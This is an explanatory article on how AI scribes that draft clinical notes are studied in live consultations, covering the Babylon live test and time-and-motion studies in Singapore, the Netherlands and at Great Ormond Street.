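# How AI Scribes That Write Consultation Notes Are Studied in Live Clinical Use

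## What is an AI scribe, and why study it in real consultations?

An AI scribe is software that turns a clinician's consultation with a patient into a draft of the clinical note. Vendors and researchers often call it an ambient scribe because it works from the ordinary conversation in the room, whereas older dictation software needs a clinician to speak the note aloud. The clinician reads the draft, edits it as needed and signs it. The signed note then goes into the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to read and write patient records.

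Health services buy AI scribes mainly to cut paperwork. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that clinicians spend almost two hours working in the EHR for every hour with patients. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial directory listed more than 88 scribes in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier.

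Estimates of how widely AI scribes are used depend on what is counted. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 28% of US physicians said they used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, a category somewhat wider than scribes. The figure was 21% in 2024. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports a much higher adoption rate of 62.6% among the 2,784 US hospitals that ran the Epic EHR in June 2025, but a hospital counted as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a scribe or was installing one, even if the hospital's own doctors never used it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) report that 14% of 1,003 UK general practitioners (GPs) surveyed in August 2025 used a scribe. *Real-world evaluation of an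 ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* measured use by consultation and found that, by December 2025, the scribe was used in about 31% of consultations in the deployment it studied.

### From conversation to signed note

KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes Jeannine Urban's check-up at a primary care practice in Pennsylvania. Her doctor did not type during the visit because an AI scribe was taking the notes. In visits like this, the patient usually gives spoken permission first, and then a phone records the conversation.

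The rules on permission to record differ from place to place. NHS England's April 2026 guidance does not require explicit consent when a scribe serves the patient's own care, but it treats transparency as essential, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). In the United States, the law on recording conversations varies by state. Of the 141 scribe users in Blease and colleagues' UK survey, 63% said they routinely asked for consent. One who did not ask compared the scribe to the dictaphone she used for referral letters, for which she had never sought consent either. Most GPs who did ask said that a tenth of patients or fewer refused. These refusals matter a little for research, because patients who decline recording are missing from any study of the resulting notes.

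Kuhn (2026) describes what happens next in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. The phone's microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the phone measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Every later step works from those numbers, so the system misses a patient's shrug or a swollen joint that the doctor sees but does not mention.

Speech recognition software then converts the sound into text by choosing the words that best fit both the signal and the patterns of language it has learned. It can get many words wrong. Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden*, describe the scribe that their employer, the US telehealth company Included Health, built for its own clinicians. On 32 recordings of mock consultations, their speech recogniser made about 26 word errors per 100 words,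 and about 21 after they gave it a list of 200 medical terms. The software may also have to work out who said what. If it gets this wrong, the meaning changes even when the words are correct. A doctor's question about chest pain can turn into a patient's complaint of chest pain, or a mother's diabetes into the patient's own.

A large language model writes the draft. It receives the transcript and instructions about layout, then builds the text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece. Many services ask for the SOAP format, which has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes or measures (objective), the clinician's assessment, and the plan. At Included Health, the model drafted three portions of the note in parallel, then checked each one using a second instruction. The median wait was 14.4 seconds. Clinicians wrote the objective part themselves. In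 *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the scribe used at Stanford Health Care fills in the physical examination as well as the history, results and plan. Physical findings are the part of a consultation that people are least likely to say aloud, so whether the scribe writes them affects what can go wrong in the draft.

The clinician then reviews the draft against their memory of the visit, edits it and signs it. At Stanford, the note also includes a statement that the patient was notified of the scribe and that the clinician checked the text. Urban's doctor showed her the summary before she left, and she could read the note again at home on the patient portal.

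### What the note is for, and who answers for it

Urban is only one of the note's readers. The next clinician relies on it to continue her care, perhaps years later and without having met her. Coders use it to justify the bill. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) also lists its use in handoffs between clinicians and as the medicolegal record, which a court or regulator will consult if something goes wrong.

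A fault can be harmless to one of these readers and serious for another. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the draft still included an examination section describing the rash. The patient might not mind, but a later doctor would assume a colleague had seen the rash, and an insurer could pay for an examination that never took place.

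The clinician who signs a note is responsible for its content, no matter who or what drafted it. Kuhn adds that recordings, transcripts and drafts may remain on a vendor's servers after the note is signed and be used in litigation. Safety therefore depends heavily on the clinician's review, and there are reasons to doubt that people review well for long. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News, "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time."

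### From test transcripts to live studies

Researchers usually start by giving a model stored transcripts of consultations and scoring its draft notes against notes by an expert. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, did this with 40 simulated consultations from ACI-Bench, a public test set, and the models' first drafts contained between 77% and 83% of the statements in the expert notes. When they used recordings of 45 real rehabilitation sessions, the drafts contained only 17% to 43% of the statements in the notes the therapists had written at the time. Part of the drop came from the therapists' much terser notes, but roughly half of what the therapists wrote had no support in the recordings. They had watched how a patient walked and felt how much help the patient needed, and had seen no reason to say so aloud. A public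 test set hides this problem almost completely when its notes come largely from the dialogue.

Simulation adds live speech and a working clinician. Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, brought 16 specialists to a simulation centre of the US Veterans Health Administration, where standardised patients (people trained to play a patient from a script) acted out cases. Two AI scribes recorded each encounter at the same time. The scripts deliberately included difficulties such as an interpreter, a family member or a noisy interruption. The specialists gave the notes an average of 36.2 out of 50 for quality. Simulation suits this sort of comparison because both products get the same conversation and researchers can include the difficulties they want to test. Brunner and colleagues call it a stress test before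 deployment, and note that studies of scribes in clinical use had reported better scores. A simulation can therefore make a scribe look worse than it does in practice, as well as better.

A live study follows a scribe through consultations with real patients. These studies range in size from a 2022 test with five general practitioners to a study of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom had adopted a scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* summarises the larger study, which used more than two years of records from five US academic centres. Most are closer in size to the 2022 test. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, 16 using data from real practice and 7 using invented cases, and the median study had 40 participants.

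### What only live use reveals

The plainest reason to study AI scribes in real consultations is to see whether clinicians will use them. A simulation can't show this because its participants are there to use the scribe. When Included Health released its scribe, clinicians were soon using it for nearly 70% of virtual primary care visits and 40% of urgent care visits, but use settled at around 10% in therapy and psychiatry, even though the software and company were the same. No score on a test transcript would have predicted that gap, and a claim about what the scribe does "for clinicians" would mean something quite different in the two groups.

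Researchers call this share utilisation, meaning the proportion of eligible visits or notes for which the clinician used the scribe. In the programme that *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes, the median was 65.4%, and the middle half of the values fell between 50.6% and 84.0%. The visits left out are unlikely to be random. At Stanford each emergency physician decided patient by patient whether to record, and a doctor may well skip the scribe for a confused patient or a crowded room. If so, the scribe's notes come from the easier consultations and will make it look better than it is.

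Clinicians also change how they work when they use a scribe, which changes the conversation it records. Urban's doctor, Dina Capalongo, now speaks her examination aloud. When she listens to the artery in a patient's neck, she might say that she hears no bruit, a murmur that can indicate narrowing. Some patients have told her they never knew why doctors listened there. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a professor of colon and rectal surgery in Minnesota, doesn't voice her findings when a patient is anxious during an uncomfortable examination, and records them after the visit instead. A gastroenterologist in Brunner and colleagues' simulation worried about becoming "more robotic than a human". That simulation used actors, so only studies in real clinics can show whether doctors end up talking that way and whether their patients mind.

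Tests on transcripts, and most simulations, judge the draft note, but the next doctor reads the signed one, which a clinician may have edited while other patients were waiting. In the UK survey, 41% of scribe users said they corrected nearly all of their generated notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of them or fewer. The survey can't show whether the second group had better drafts or read them less carefully.

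### Which method measures which outcome

Live studies look at a handful of outcomes, and each has a method that suits it. Every method also has a blind spot.

| Outcome | Usual method | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time | EHR logs of clinicians' activity, or an observer with a clock | In the logs, work away from the screen; with an observer, evenings and weekends |
| Attention to the patient | An observer in the room, or video | How the attention felt to the patient |
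| Workload | Questionnaires and interviews with clinicians | Actual minutes, and the views of those who did not answer |
| Note content | Comparison of draft notes with signed notes | Mistakes that the clinician left in place |
| Errors | Audit of notes against a recording or transcript | Findings that nobody said aloud |
| Patient experience | Patient questionnaires and interviews | Whether the note is right |

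Researchers tend to use data that are easy to collect. Ekstrom examined six prominent evaluations of scribes in real use. Five relied at least partly on clinician surveys, and three used EHR activity logs. None measured communication between clinician and patient with a validated instrument (a questionnaire or coding scheme already tested for this purpose), and none reported results separately by patients' language or demographic group. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations and worked alone, so they don't cover the whole field. Still, the missing measurements are the ones that take more work, because someone would have to sit in on consultations or find enough patients who speak through an interpreter.

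Suppose that, according to the logs, a doctor with a new scribe spends two minutes less on each note. The drafts may be good, or the doctor may have stopped reading them closely. Comparing drafts with signed notes would not distinguish these explanations, because there would be few edits in both cases. An audit against the recording could distinguish them if the recording still exists, but Included Health, for one, does not keep its transcripts. If the doubtful line in the note is that the abdomen was soft, even a perfect recording may contain no evidence of it, and only the people who were in the room could check.

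## How did one small live test combine four methods?

Researchers at Babylon, a digital health company whose clinicians saw patients by video, built an AI scribe on an older kind of language model. Five of the company's GPs used it in their ordinary clinics. *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* (Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) describes the project from the first interviews to three weeks of live use. The paper won a best-paper award for human-centred work at a language-technology conference.

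The study's design is still current, though the software is long out of date. The team studied the same five people through interviews, observation, a survey and software logs, so readers can see what one method picked up and another missed. Eight of the paper's ten authors worked for Babylon, as did every clinician who took part.

### Seven interviews about taking notes

Before the design work began, the lead author interviewed five GPs and two advanced nurse practitioners for an hour each about how they wrote their notes. Six of the seven said that ten-minute slots forced them to type while the patient was talking, because leaving the note until afterwards would make them late for the next patient. They would rather have given the patient their full attention. Five saw the note only as a record. The other two said that writing it helped them organise their thoughts and arrive at a plan,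 so an automatic draft might deprive them of that help.

The team sorted what it heard into five note-taking styles:

- Touch-typers write the note during the call.
- Sketchers put in placeholder text and expand it afterwards.
- Doodlers use the note fields as scratch space, for text that may end up somewhere else or nowhere.
- Memorisers listen, and write nearly everything once the call is over.
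- The last group writes on paper, so that the patient does not hear a keyboard and feel ignored.

About 90% of the clinicians in the later rounds were touch-typers, sketchers or doodlers, so the scribe would mostly serve people who already wrote something during the call.

The interviews also revealed situations that a scribe would probably handle badly. All seven clinicians said they recorded things that nobody says aloud, such as how the patient looks on the video feed. Patients often bring several problems to one appointment, and five of the clinicians said they gave each problem its own paragraph. Six talked about patients they suspected of lying, but a doctor's unspoken doubts are missing from the conversation that a scribe works from. Babylon's patients could read their notes, so the clinician had to justify a treatment decision without accusing the patient.

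### Three designs on video

Five GPs who were new to the project then watched videos of three possible designs. The first showed a live transcript during the call and the note at the end. The second showed nothing until the call was over. The third showed the note being written during the call.

All five GPs disliked the transcript, which they thought would distract them. They were also uneasy about waiting until the end for a note, because they would not know whether the software had caught the main points. They strongly preferred the third design, which would let them check the note as they went and remind them what they had already asked.

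The team had expected saved time to be the tool's main attraction, but the GPs thought it would do more to improve the quality of the consultation by freeing them to concentrate on the patient. The GPs were guessing, because they had only watched a video. In the live test, clinicians who had used the tool were later asked about both ideas.

### A hidden clinician plays the software

In the third round, GPs used a simulated scribe. The software had not been built yet, so a hidden person did its work. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the name around 1980 for doctoral research on a calendar program that took typed requests in ordinary English. In the early trials, Kelley interpreted the requests from behind a curtain.

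At Babylon, a GP held a video consultation with an actor while looking at a mock-up of the company's record system, built in Google Slides. Another Babylon clinician, who co-wrote the paper, listened in and added the note to the shared slides one sentence at a time. The actor followed a tight script, so the hidden clinician could use sentences written in advance. Each of the five GPs, again new to the project, did three of these consultations, for a urinary tract infection, sinusitis and a mental health problem.

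Wizard of Oz studies have long used prepared text. In *Wizard of Oz Studies*, Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg point out that people type slowly and make small mistakes, so a wizard who typed every answer afresh would soon reveal that a person was replying. For a simulated travel agency, they prepared about 40 pages of replies. They thought the effort worthwhile because people adapt to the limits of existing software, so watching them use it reveals little about what they would ideally want. They also took seriously the objection that someone only pretending to book a holiday may not explore the alternatives as a real customer would. A GP talking to an actor is in a similar position, because there is no real illness to miss.

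In their first mock consultation, all five GPs wrote their own notes as usual and compared them with the generated note after the call. By the third, their approaches differed. Some glanced at the panel, saw that a point was there and turned back to the patient. Others jotted down a few words during the call and replaced them with the generated text at the end. Two read the generated note back to the patient as a check. Two complained that the text appeared too slowly, but the delay came from a person working in Google Slides, so the test didn't measure the real software's speed.

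All five said the generated notes were of value, but a fellow clinician had written them, so their approval supports the design but is hardly any evidence of the software's accuracy. *Automating Clinical Documentation with Digital Scribes* (Li, Crampton and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this problem by varying the quality of the notes. In the study, 24 primary care physicians in Toronto took part in simulated consultations with three kinds of note: one from software, one from software that a medical resident then improved, and one that the resident wrote alone. Even the software's notes relied on human help, because researchers corrected its transcripts first. Every physician also saw the three kinds in the same order, with the resident's own notes last, so a better reaction to those could partly reflect practice.

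### Retraining the model

Babylon's scribe used BART, a publicly available model already trained to summarise news articles. The company trained it further on 10,000 of its own consultation transcripts and notes. Developers today can often change what a scribe writes by rewording its instructions, but Babylon's team had to change the training data and retrain the model. They did so for two reasons.

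The GPs wanted to see the note during the call, but the existing model needed the complete transcript before it could write anything. The team matched sentences in old notes to the transcript sentences they most resembled, then used the matches to train the model to write from successive chunks of conversation. The new version could only add text, so lines the GP had already checked would not change. It also could not correct earlier lines that turned out to be wrong. If a patient said the pain had started on Monday and later corrected that to Friday, the GP would have to notice and fix the note.

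The team also feared that a faulty draft could put errors into the record or sway the clinician's decision. For safety, they removed diagnosis and treatment advice from the training data so that the model would draft only the history and examination.

Knoll and colleagues present both changes as results of the three preparatory rounds, but the evidence they cite for the second comes from a separate study of errors. In that study, *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five GPs listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected several notes for each. The notes from Babylon's BART models averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in notes by the doctors who had held the consultations. Moramarco and colleagues deliberately used ten different models to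 get a wide range of mistakes, so these figures are not error rates for the scribe in the live test. They were still reason enough to be cautious about a tool that was about to be used during real appointments.

### Three weeks in a live clinic

The live test involved five GPs, three women and two men. To take part, a GP had to have worked at Babylon for at least six months, consult there for at least ten hours a week and have a fast enough internet connection for researchers to watch. They also had to be willing to use the scribe for three weeks and join every research activity. The sample therefore excluded anyone who disliked the idea of the tool enough to refuse it, although Knoll and colleagues say some participants began as sceptics.

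Each GP had an hour of training. The trainers warned them that the scribe could not pick up anything unspoken and that they remained legally responsible for the note. The researchers also told the GPs to keep recording the key information by hand as a precaution. This was sensible because real patients were involved, but it meant that the test could not show how much typing the scribe would save a GP who relied on it.

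The researchers interviewed each GP before the test and for an hour afterwards. They also watched each one at work every week, for four hours in total. The GPs answered a short survey after consultations, and the company's software logged events such as copying text from the draft. Between interviews, the researchers sent the GPs questions by private message.

Patients were not participants, because Babylon treated the scribe as part of its normal service, but researchers asked permission before watching a consultation. The script said that "training doctors and support staff" sometimes observed clinics to learn how the company used its internal systems. It did not mention that software was drafting a note from the conversation, which would be hard to reconcile with the transparency NHS England now expects.

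The GPs held 307 consultations with the scribe.

| GP | Consultations | Share of the draft copied | Overlap between draft and signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 97% | 50% |
| D | 18 | 50% | 34% |
| C | 69 | 42% | 22% |
| B | 81 | 23% | 13% |
| E | 38 | 13% | 19% |

The third column comes from the logs. The last column is a text-matching score that estimates how much of the signed note's wording was also in the draft.

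GP A copied nearly everything, but the draft matched only half the text of A's signed notes. A may not have rewritten the other half, since the scribe produced no diagnosis or plan and A had to write those parts. An overlap of 50% may be close to the most that such a scribe could reach. GP E copied less than GP B but had a higher overlap, possibly because the score also counts matching words that a doctor typed independently, and findings such as "no fever" can be worded in only a few ways.

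The number of consultations is harder to interpret because Knoll and colleagues do not report how many each GP held in total, so readers cannot calculate the share in which each GP used the scribe. Ten hours a week for three weeks would fit about 180 ten-minute appointments, but GP D logged 18. D may have been away, had longer appointments, or left the scribe off for most patients.

The GPs also rated three aspects of their work before and after the test, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Their average rating rose from 4.8 to 5.5 for writing up notes within the ten minutes, from 6.2 to 8.3 for focusing on the patient, and from 5.8 to 6.8 for multitasking during consultations. (Five whole-number scores cannot average 5.5 or 8.3, so someone may have given a half point or skipped the later questions.) The largest gain was in focusing on the patient, as the GPs who watched the videos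 had predicted. The participants may also have expected to report this gain, since they had agreed to try the tool and were giving their ratings to the company that made it.

### Where the methods pull apart

In the closing interviews, all five GPs said they would like to keep using the scribe, but the logs show that one of them had copied 13% of the drafts and another 23%. Knoll and colleagues could have judged the scribe a complete success if they had only interviewed the GPs, or concluded that two of the five had little use for it if they had only counted copying.

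The GPs may have wanted to keep the tool even though they copied little from it. A GP who reads the growing note to check that nothing is missing benefits without copying from it, and GPs had done this in the preparatory rounds. They were also told to keep taking notes by hand, which would have reduced copying. But an employee loses nothing by telling the company's own researchers that they would like to keep a free tool. I would put more weight on what the GPs did than on what they said they wanted, though the logs don't record reading, the use that would best explain the difference.

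Observation showed when GPs used the drafts, which neither the interviews nor the logs did. In the first sessions, every GP ignored the draft and wrote their own notes. By the end, every GP was copying at least part of it. All five also went back to manual notes in difficult consultations, such as those with several connected problems, a patient who over-explained or a mental health concern. This affects how to interpret the table, because a GP who copies the whole draft in simple cases and none of it in hard ones can end up with the same percentage as a GP who copies half of every draft. The first pattern is more worrying for a tool meant to relieve pressure.

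The observations do not fit GP A's 97% very well. A GP who ignored the drafts at first, and again in hard cases, could reach that figure only if those occasions were very rare. Alternatively, the calculation may have left out consultations in which A copied nothing. Knoll and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. In four hours, the observers could have seen only about 24 ten-minute appointments, less than a quarter of the 101 that A held.

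GPs now describe the opposite habit. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) surveyed 598 UK GPs. The 240 who were using a scribe reported using it especially for complex consultations. Newer models probably handle complicated histories better, and a GP who no longer has to take notes while talking to the patient gains more when there is a lot to write down. But Derksen and colleagues asked GPs what they did, whereas the Babylon researchers watched GPs work, and doctors may not notice how often they give up on a draft when a consultation gets hard.

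A comparison of the drafts with the signed notes also showed that the GPs always changed the generated text before using it. They corrected errors, split the text into paragraphs, replaced "on Saturday" with a date and altered pronouns to suit their own style. Some of these edits made the note safer and others were a matter of taste, but the paper does not report how many were of each kind.

### What the paper leaves out

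Knoll and colleagues give no detailed results from the survey that followed consultations, and they attribute no finding to the private messages. The missing survey results matter because only the survey collected GPs' views of a particular consultation while they still remembered it. Those answers could have shown whether GP E found the drafts useful on days when E copied nothing.

The team only partly answered two of its questions. It asked how many consultations it took before a GP began to use the drafts, but reports only that no GP used them at the start and all did by the end. It also asked whether there were safety issues to address. The paper describes the kinds of corrections the GPs made, but gives no count of errors in the live drafts and no check for errors left in signed notes. It also reports no time measurements, although the logs had timestamps.

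The paper lists the small number of clinicians and the short test as limitations, since three weeks may not represent long-term use. It adds that a design based on UK practice may need substantial changes elsewhere. A longer test of the same system became unlikely soon afterwards, when Babylon placed two units into administration, including its research and AI division (Davies, 2023, *Online healthcare company Babylon places two units into administration*).

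### What became of the real-time note

Knoll and colleagues considered real-time output a requirement and expected it to be a key challenge for later systems. But Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues (2025) write in *FactsR* that most scribes still produce the note only after the consultation, partly because running a large model throughout is expensive and partly because a model that has the whole conversation can write a more coherent note. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, the draft was usually ready less than a minute after the clinician stopped recording.

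This does not prove the Babylon GPs wrong, because they wanted to catch omissions while they could still ask the patient about them. A draft that arrives after the patient has left cannot help with that, however quickly it comes. Hansen and colleagues, who work for the scribe company Corti, have returned to the idea with a system that lists short facts during the consultation. The clinician can delete facts or add to them, and the system writes the note from the final list.

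Hansen and colleagues tested it on the 57 mock consultations that Babylon had recorded and released. They scored how much of the doctor's own note the generated note captured, and the score rose from 0.81 to 0.93 when they simulated a clinician correcting the list of facts. But the simulated corrections came from the doctor's note, so some improvement was almost guaranteed, and they acknowledge this circularity. Their simulation also could not test whether a working GP would keep correcting a list of facts while a patient is talking.

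## What can an observer in the room measure?

An observer can time what clinicians do, though Babylon's researchers published no timings from watching GPs at work. *Understanding Nursing Workflow for Inpatient Education Delivery* defines a time-and-motion study as one in which an observer continuously records what a person does and how long each action takes. Researchers have used this method in live studies of AI scribes in Singapore, the Netherlands and London. All three studies found that clinicians spent a smaller share of their time on notes or other computer work, but the size of the reduction varied a good deal, partly because the teams told their observers to count different things.

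### From a task list to a set of timings

Researchers begin by listing the tasks that observers will time. GOSH DRIVE, the innovation unit at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, used seven categories in a study across several NHS sites. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists them as computer notes, handwritten notes, orders, reading records or scans, direct care, other indirect care, and absence.

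Doctors often do two things at once, so researchers need a rule for recording overlapping tasks. At GOSH, talking to or examining a patient counted as direct care only if the clinician was doing nothing else. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) had an observer time talking and hands-on tasks separately, then measured how much they overlapped.

Observers then practise. For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, a former emergency medical technician shadowed doctors in a pilot session, noted every doubtful case and discussed it with the research team, who settled the rules before collecting any data. The published STAMP checklist covers this preparation. *Quantifying the demand for hospital care services* lists its nine headings, which include the task categories, the observers and how they record data.

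During the consultation, the observer presses a button whenever the clinician changes task. In *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, observers followed trainee doctors using a tablet program that required at least one activity to be selected at all times, so the record had no gaps. GOSH's timing app lagged, so observers opened it before the patient came in. The app's own total was too long, so the analysts had to add up the times for the separate tasks.

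Finally, two people should time the same consultation to see whether they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance. If two observers agree 95% of the time and would agree 80% of the time by chance, kappa is (95 − 80) / (100 − 80), or 0.75. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, required a kappa of at least 0.90. They filmed nine primary care physicians in Toronto, with colleagues playing the patients, so that two coders could code the same video. The team reviewed together any recording that scored below 0.90.

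A second observer is harder to fit into a real consulting room. In a Singapore study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) decided a second observer would be too intrusive and did not check agreement between observers. Their five observers practised together on mock consultations until they agreed on definitions, and each clinician had the same observer with and without the scribe. An observer who counted eye contact generously would therefore inflate the figures for both conditions. This precaution fails if the observer becomes more generous when the scribe is on.

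### Typing, or just an open window

Most studies of how scribes affect doctors' time use EHR logs, which may count all the time a note's window is open as time spent working on the note. If a doctor opens a note, examines a patient's knee for four minutes and then returns to it, the log may include those four minutes, whereas an observer stops the clock when the doctor leaves the keyboard. Tan and colleagues give this as their reason for putting observers in the room.

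The advantage depends on the task list, though. In the Singapore study, "documentation time" meant all the time a clinician spent using the computer before, during and immediately after the consultation. Reading a scan report or ordering a blood test would count. With the scribe, it also included the wait for the draft, usually 10 to 30 seconds, and the time spent checking the draft and copying it into the EHR. The observers did not time these parts separately, so although their figure excludes time when a window was open but idle, it can't be used to work out how much less the clinicians typed.

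Murray and colleagues did separate the parts, and the size of the saving depends heavily on which ones are counted. They report that the scribe cut documentation time, defined as typing, handwriting and pasting, by 69%, from 329 seconds to 100. This leaves out scrolling, which rose from 10 seconds to 40, and the 29 seconds spent waiting for the draft. If both are added, assuming they did not overlap, the totals are 339 and 169 seconds, a cut of half. Neither measure would include time spent reading a draft without touching the mouse.

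### Nine experienced users in Singapore

Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe, Note Buddy, which drafts notes from consultations in English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil or Cantonese. When the study began in December 2024, 27 clinicians had each generated at least 30 notes with it in the previous three months. Tan and colleagues selected nine of these clinicians, from seven specialties, whose clinics fitted the observers' schedules. The nine had been in practice for an average of almost 21 years. The researchers deliberately chose experienced users and say the results show the scribe at its best, so the results are a poor guide to a clinician's first month with it.

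Each clinician picked two clinic sessions no more than two weeks apart, one with the scribe and one without, and was asked to choose sessions with similar patients. The clinicians also decided which session came first, and four started with the scribe. Observers observed 169 consultations, 78 of them with the scribe.

| Measure | Without scribe | With scribe | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
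|---|---|---|---|
| Computer time per patient | 5.3 min | 4.5 min | −0.8 min (−1.5 to −0.05) |
| Share of consultation with eye contact | 69.6% | 77.1% | +7.4 points (1.9 to 13.0) |
| Consultation length | 11.5 min | 10.9 min | −0.7 min (−2.6 to 1.1) |
| Total time per patient | 13.7 min | 13.2 min | −0.6 min (−2.6 to 1.4) |

The adjusted differences account for variation in clinicians' habits and for whether the patient was new. The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For computer time, that range is a reduction of between three seconds and a minute and a half per patient.

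The eye contact result is firmer, and software logs could not have measured it. The increase in minutes was modest, however. Based on the averages, clinicians looked at the patient for about 8.0 minutes of a consultation without the scribe and 8.4 minutes with it. The percentage rose partly because consultations with the scribe were slightly shorter.

Tan and colleagues found no clear change in total time. Their best estimate was a reduction of 0.6 minutes, which is most of the 0.8 minutes saved at the computer, but it was not statistically significant because patients' visits vary so much in length. The study could not rule out a saving of two minutes per patient, or an increase of one. Tan and colleagues conclude that scribes move clinicians' effort towards the patient and should not be expected to speed up a clinic, but the second claim goes further than the data.

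A bigger worry is that the clinicians chose which sessions to use the scribe in. The two sets of sessions had similar numbers of patients and similar shares of new ones, but two follow-up visits can differ greatly in difficulty. A clinician who likes the scribe might, perhaps without meaning to, save it for a clinic where it is likely to do well. Tossing a coin to decide which session in each pair used the scribe would have removed this problem with almost no effort.

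The Dutch study makes the time saving more believable. Van Linschoten and colleagues observed 12 GPs who had never used a scribe, for two days without it and, after two weeks of practice, for two days with it. The researchers counted only time spent on the note, including waiting for the draft, pasting it and editing it. Over 535 consultations, the scribe saved 43 seconds per consultation (31 to 56), close to Singapore's 48. Consultations were 61 seconds shorter on average, but the interval ran from 132 seconds shorter to one second longer. Saving time on notes may not shorten a visit, in part because some GPs used to type while the patient undressed for an examination and, with the scribe, spent that time waiting.

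### The Great Ormond Street evaluation

GOSH's study was far larger. Its observers sat in at five London sites: three acute hospitals, a community hospital and a GP practice. The main analysis covered 2,095 consultations by 104 clinicians. The observers timed the clinicians first without a scribe and then with one made by Tortus, a company that had worked with GOSH since 2023.

The median share of a session spent on direct care rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. Adjusted for differences between clinicians and types of appointment, the gain was 14.8 percentage points (13.6 to 15.7), twice the gain in eye contact in Singapore. The median session length fell from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes. Averaged across clinicians, sessions became 5.9% shorter (2.1% to 9.6%).

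GOSH (2025) announced that the technology let clinicians spend "nearly a quarter more time with patients". That figure is the relative rise in the share of session time spent on direct care, which went from 70% to 86.5%, an increase of 23.6%. The minutes rose less because the sessions were shorter. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 12.9 minutes of direct care before and 14.6 after, an increase of 13% or 14%. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, repeat GOSH's figure as 28%.

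Two of GOSH's rules probably make the gain look larger than a patient would notice. Under one of them, asking about chest pain while typing does not count as direct care. If the scribe does the typing, the same question counts, even though the conversation is the same length. Singapore's measure has a similar problem in reverse, because it can miss close listening when the doctor is looking at a swollen ankle.

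Under the other rule, GOSH's analysts discarded anything a clinician did after the patient had left. A scribe can move work into that period. In the Toronto simulation, physicians typed for 194 seconds during the visit without the scribe and not at all with it, but the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209, a difference just short of statistical significance. Under GOSH's rule, the reduction in typing would count in the scribe's favour and the extra time afterwards would be left out. Tan and colleagues did count computer work straight after the consultation, which may help explain why their saving is smaller.

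### From actors to real clinics

GOSH had already tested the Tortus scribe in simulations with actors, so those results can be compared with its results in practice. *Use of an ambient artificial intelligence tool to improve quality* (Balloch, Sridharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a day of mock consultations with eight clinicians, in which a person timed each station. Balloch is Tortus's chief of staff, according to GOSH DRIVE. Consultations were 193 seconds (26.3%) shorter with the scribe. The time clinicians spent talking to the family did not change significantly.

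The time saving largely disappeared in real clinics. When 11 clinicians used the scribe with real families at GOSH, direct care rose from 71% to 80% of the consultation, but the average length stayed at 20 minutes. The later study at five sites found the 5.9% reduction. The use of actors in the mock consultations may partly explain the difference. When the doctor stops typing, a worried parent may have another question, but an actor who has finished the script has nothing to add. The mock consultations also had to fit both a note and a letter into 20 minutes, which would have made slow typing an unusually large problem.

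Observers could not cover every setting in the main study. In an emergency department, GOSH relied on the department's own records, which showed that clinicians saw 10.4 patients per shift with the scribe, compared with 9.1 before. GOSH DRIVE projected from this one department, where 24 clinicians used the tool, that scribes could free £658 million worth of emergency care a year across England. The projection assumes that doctors would spend 80% of the time saved seeing more patients. That share may be too high, because London ambulance crews with the scribe spent three minutes less at the scene with patients they took to hospital, but the number of patients they saw per shift hardly changed.

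### What changes when someone is watching

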